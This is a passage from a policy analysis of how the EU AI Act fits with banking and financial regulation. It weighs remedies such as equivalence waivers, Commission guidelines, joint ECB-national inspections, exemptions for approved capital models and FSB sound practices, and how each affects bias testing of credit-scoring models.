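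The product law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty it replaces, and the overall level of protection must not fall. The Commission's power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which mainly bind providers and their supply chains, so a firm that only uses the system keeps its duties under Articles 26 and 27. The Commission must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027, and either the Parliament or the Council can veto them.

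Lawmakers made a bigger change for machine makers by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. Products under Section A must meet the Act's requirements directly, while almost none of the Act applies to products under Section B. Lawmakers also ordered the Commission to write AI requirements into the machinery regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, when the Act's duties for other products start. A maker of industrial robots will then have one law to follow, with roughly the same duties it would have had without the change.

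Neither section lists a financial law. The argument for adding one is that banks, like lift makers, already have a demanding supervisor and shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. Ireland made a related suggestion in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of governments' comments on a draft of the July amendments. It suggested defining "financial institution" by a list of laws similar to Annex I, which would have settled which firms can use deemed compliance. The adopted amendments contain no such definition.

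An honest equivalence test would probably save banks little, though. The test asks whether the other law protects health, safety or fundamental rights, and the capital rules protect the bank's solvency. Taking the duties on a credit model in turn:

- **Data governance** would fail, because the capital rules require data that represent the bank's borrowers and don't require a comparison between groups of applicants.
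- **Human oversight** might pass, since one trained credit officer can satisfy both laws.
- **Cybersecurity** might pass for a bank that includes attacks specific to AI in its tests under DORA.

The EBA's loan guidelines come closer to the AI Act on bias, but they are guidance, and the power requires binding law. Banks could even lose from the change if lawmakers applied the same test to the relief banks already have, because Article 17(4) waives ten of the thirteen parts of quality management without requiring that financial law protect applicants equally well.

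Copying the machinery solution would be harder still. The machinery regulation applies to machine manufacturers, but the capital rules cover only banks, so moving the AI duties into the capital rules would exempt online lenders without a bank licence, credit bureaus and software firms. To avoid that, lawmakers would also have to amend the laws on consumer credit, mortgages and insurance, and find a place in law for the credit bureaus' duties. The July amendments took about eight months to pass, even with a deadline approaching. A separate reform for finance could hardly be ready before the credit scoring duties start in December 2027.

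### Guidelines on how the laws fit together

Article 96(1)(e) requires the Commission to write guidelines on how the AI Act relates to other EU law, including how authorities can enforce the laws consistently. The Commission is still preparing them. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission's list as reposted by the Cypriot organisation EOC, gives the example of a joint text with the European Data Protection Board on data protection law. MLex's *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay* reports that the guidelines will miss the legal deadline and mentions data protection, product safety, online platforms and copyright. Neither gives financial law as an example, and the Commission does not appear to have published anything on it by early December 2026.

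Two other texts on the Commission's list may help banks sooner. One will explain what counts as a substantial modification, which should show whether a bank's yearly recalibration triggers a new conformity assessment. The other will cover responsibilities along the supply chain. Martovoy, Laurent and Miroshnichenko (2026), in *EU Digital Package*, a lobbying paper for the Luxembourg Bankers' Association, ask when a bank that adapts a bought system becomes its provider. They mention banks that train a language model further to meet national rules, connect it to a library of local regulations, or configure it with long instructions. The question is fair even though it comes from a lobby, because a bank that does this to comply with one law may take on a full set of duties under another.

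Guidelines could also settle smaller disputes, such as whether the waiver in Article 26(5) covers the duty to stop using a dangerous system. They would reduce work that firms do only out of caution. Hogan Lovells notes that firms have to make conservative assumptions because they are unsure which statistical tools count as AI. But guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission cannot use them to give the ECB a legal basis for sharing its findings or to add motor insurance to the high-risk list.

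Guidance also has to arrive in time. In comments on the draft amendments, Denmark asked for it at least six months before the duties apply, which for credit scoring would mean early June 2027. The adopted text contains no such rule, only recitals stating that supporting measures should be in place "in due time".

The European Parliament also prefers guidance. Its non-binding resolution of 25 November 2025, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector*, calls for practical guidance on applying existing financial law to AI, whereas guidance under Article 96 covers how to apply the AI Act. A motor insurer or a robo-adviser could learn from guidance on financial law what its supervisor expects, although neither has high-risk duties under the AI Act.

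In its resolution, the Parliament wanted authorities to exchange more information and watch for gaps that harm consumers, but warned that additional legislation would bring complexity and uncertainty. Eight months later, lawmakers still hadn't given the ECB an explicit legal basis to share what it learns about a bank's AI. Guidance can't provide one, so on this point the Parliament's reluctance to add legislation hinders the cooperation it requested.

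It also advised supervisors to put tangible, operational risks ahead of abstract or theoretical ones. That is sensible for a supervisor with few AI specialists, but it could mislead one who treats bias as theoretical, because unequal refusals don't interrupt any service and go unnoticed until someone compares the groups.

### One lead supervisor, one visit or one file

Martovoy and colleagues want financial supervisors to lead on all AI in finance, because these supervisors already know how banks manage risks and suppliers. Article 74(6) of the AI Act does part of this for banks by default, and Germany went further by putting BaFin in charge of banks' chatbots. The remaining problem is mostly how to divide responsibility for large banks between the ECB and the national authority.

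Making the ECB the lead supervisor for both AI law and banking rules would probably require a change to the EU treaties, which let lawmakers give it supervisory tasks only in the prudential field. Making the national authority the lead would let it overrule the ECB on a capital model, and no one has seriously proposed that. A lead authority that only coordinated meetings and forwarded documents is feasible and would save banks some duplicate requests, but it would not settle whether a credit model may use a postcode that predicts default but keeps minority applicants out.

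Joint inspections would do more for applicants. If an ECB inspector and a specialist from BaFin's AI team examined the same credit model in the same week, the inspector might find that it overestimates defaults in a poor district and consider the error harmless to the bank. The BaFin specialist could immediately ask how many people the bank refused there. The bank would explain its data only once, and if the model needed changing, both supervisors could discuss the new version before the bank built it. There is some support for this approach from the United States, where Agarwal and colleagues found signs that supervision of state-chartered banks was stricter when a state and a federal supervisor both oversaw them every year than after the two began to take turns.

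Inspectors on a joint inspection would still have no legal basis for showing each other confidential findings. Similarly, Article 75a(8), added in July, lets the AI Office use what it collects in its investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act. If it found serious errors in a loan-scoring tool made by a language-model company, that information could not be used to support a decision about a bank's capital.

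The EBA planned to spend part of 2026 and 2027 on cooperation between financial supervisors and market surveillance authorities. It can organise common training, compare how authorities interpret the same duty and help them agree on what to ask banks for. This work should reduce conflicting guidance, but it can't remove legal limits on sharing confidential files.

The closest thing to a joint inspection in current law may be the AI regulatory sandbox, in which a firm develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before launch. Each member state must have one running by 2 August 2027. If a system also falls under another authority's remit, Article 57(10) requires the organisers to involve that authority. A bank could therefore bring a redesigned scoring model to the market surveillance authority and the national banking supervisor at the same time. It's less clear that the article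 covers the ECB, and a sandbox can probably take only a few banks at once. The Parliament asked the Commission and supervisors to assess whether sandboxes specific to finance would be worthwhile.

It would be simpler for the bank to keep one shared set of documents on each model, with a common description, a record of changes, the test results for each risk grade and the results for each group of applicants. Martovoy and colleagues similarly propose a single risk and impact assessment, made of modules that a firm can reuse under data protection law, DORA and the AI Act. A bank can already organise its records this way, as long as each authority finds everything it needs.

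The file would always need to include results by applicant group. Otherwise, an AI authority that read only the tests run for the prudential supervisor would find no more unfair treatment than that supervisor does.

Banks would also like to report each incident once. Martovoy and colleagues want the proposed EU portal to be the only channel for reports under DORA, the General Data Protection Regulation and the EU's general cybersecurity law. The ECB wants to keep DORA out of the portal, at least at first. More important for safety, the Luxembourg bankers ask lawmakers to reconsider or remove two of DORA's tests for a major incident, geographical spread and service downtime, because they think neither measures how severe a cyber incident is. In the earlier example, a six-hour cloud outage met the thresholds for downtime and affected clients. Without the downtime test, it would meet only the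 threshold for affected clients, unless it also cost enough or drew enough complaints. The bank might then not have to report that its customers couldn't get a loan decision all day.

### Exempting models that a banking supervisor has approved

In the Luxembourg bankers' most far-reaching request, Martovoy and colleagues argue that models banks have already validated under prudential rules, such as internal models for capital, should not face "duplicative" AI Act obligations. They accept that credit scoring may stay in the high-risk class, with proportionate requirements. They also want the Act to exclude regression and similar techniques from its definition of an AI system.

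Much depends on how lawmakers would read the word "duplicative". On a narrow reading, the bank would skip only work it has already done, such as describing the model, measuring its accuracy and recording how often staff overrule it. There is a good case for this, because supervisors already approve and inspect internal models, and a second accuracy test of the same model would seldom find anything new. A market surveillance authority could achieve most of the same result without an amendment by accepting the bank's existing validation report as evidence.

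On a broad reading, the model would leave the AI Act's high-risk class altogether. The consumer case against this holds even if the banks' validators are skilled, because a model can pass all their checks on capital while shutting out reliable borrowers, as in the earlier example of the poor district. The ECB has also made clear that checking the AI Act's requirements is not its job.

The exemption would also end the conflict that worries the ECB, but only by leaving a single authority, whose main concern is solvency. The bank would get consistent instructions, but nobody would have to ask before launch whether using postcodes excludes a minority.

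A broad exemption would also affect competition. Only banks with approved internal models could use it, and those are mostly large. Small banks on the standard approach and online lenders would still have to test their models for bias, even if those models were much simpler. Large banks would also have a reason to use their capital models for lending decisions as widely as possible, because a model used for both purposes is high-risk today but would become exempt.

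The request to exclude regressions from the definition of AI would free more models from high-risk duties. Suppose a large bank has ten consumer scoring models, of which six are regressions, three are machine-learning models that its supervisor has approved, and one comes from a software firm. If lawmakers granted both requests in full, only the software firm's model would keep its high-risk duties. The ECB had made a narrower request, to exclude regressions only from the high-risk class. Excluding them from the definition of AI would also take them outside the Act's bans, so a lender could use a regression for the kind of social scoring that the Act forbids AI systems to do, unless another law prohibited it.

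A compromise would let the evidence banks prepare under prudential rules count toward the AI law's requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight, while keeping the bias tests, the fundamental rights assessment and the explanation to the applicant. This would address the bankers' stated complaint about duplication. It would not satisfy a bank whose real objection is the cost of bias testing, which overlaps very little with existing work.

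Martovoy and colleagues also want providers that conclude their tool is not high-risk to give the buyer a short summary of the reasons, which would help close a gap. A bank that buys an assistant to summarise loan files could then see whether the provider assumed that credit officers would read the full file.

### Shared standards

Harmonised standards could also reduce conflicts between authorities in different countries that demand different things from the same scoring system. If a standard specified how to measure accuracy and which differences between groups a lender must examine, a software firm could build one product for the whole EU. In July lawmakers also told the Commission to request standards that make it easier to comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. That instruction does not cover financial law, so banks themselves will have to connect the general AI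 standards to the capital rules.

A standard cannot determine how much accuracy a bank should give up for a smaller difference in approval rates, because that choice involves weighing the interests of borrowers and, to a small extent, those of depositors. A standard could at least require the bank to record both the accuracy and the difference in approval rates, so that the two authorities would have the same facts when they disagree.

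The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the global financial system, has produced a looser baseline. XBRL International's *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB consulted from 10 June to 22 July on 12 sound practices, which also cover generative and agentic AI. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), four practices concern the whole firm, including board oversight and clear accountability. Six cover a system's life cycle, from the first risk assessment and the choice of model to data, explanations, performance and human oversight. The last two deal with cyber and technology risks and with suppliers.

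In its reply, GFMA (2026), a global lobby group for financial markets firms, welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership. Practices are easier to welcome when they impose no requirements, and the FSB stressed that it did not intend to create a new international standard, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported on 16 October that the released report also has 12 practices.

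The practices are most useful where domestic guidance offers the least. SR 26-2, the federal guidance on models, gives an American bank no instructions for running a generative assistant, so the bank could use the FSB's list to decide what to test and who is responsible for the results. An EU bank could apply the list to tools outside the AI Act's high-risk class, such as claims handling in its insurance arm. For credit scoring, however, the list would be a third document to compare with the Act and the EBA's guidelines.

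The FSB's purpose limits how much its practices can help applicants. Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* describes them as focused on risks relevant to financial institutions and financial stability. Orrick does not list discrimination among their subjects, though a bank could address it under data governance.

### Remedies against problems

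The table shows the likely effect of each remedy on a bank's credit model and on the AI tools around it. Joint inspections are the only remedy that should reduce all three problems.

| Remedy | Duplication | Conflict | Gap | Would it need new EU law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off equivalent duties in finance | Falls a little | Little effect | Small risk of a new one | Yes |
| Move the AI duties into financial law | Falls | Falls if one authority enforces everything | Opens for bureaus and software firms unless lawmakers amend several laws | Yes |
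| Commission guidelines | Falls where firms repeat work out of caution | Falls where authorities read the law differently | Little effect | No |
| Lead supervisor who coordinates | Falls a little | Little effect | Little effect | Probably not |
| Joint inspections | Falls | Falls | Narrows | Probably, for the ECB to share findings |
| One shared file per model | Falls | Falls a little | Widens if the file has no results for groups | No |
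| Exempt approved models completely | Disappears for large banks | Disappears | Opens for their applicants | Yes |
| Accept prudential evidence, keep the bias tests | Falls | Little effect | Little effect | Partly |
| Exclude regressions from the AI Act | Falls | Falls | Opens for applicants scored by regression | Yes |
| Harmonised standards | May rise at first | Falls between countries | Little effect | No |
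| FSB sound practices | May rise slightly | Little effect | Narrows for generative AI and unlisted uses | No |
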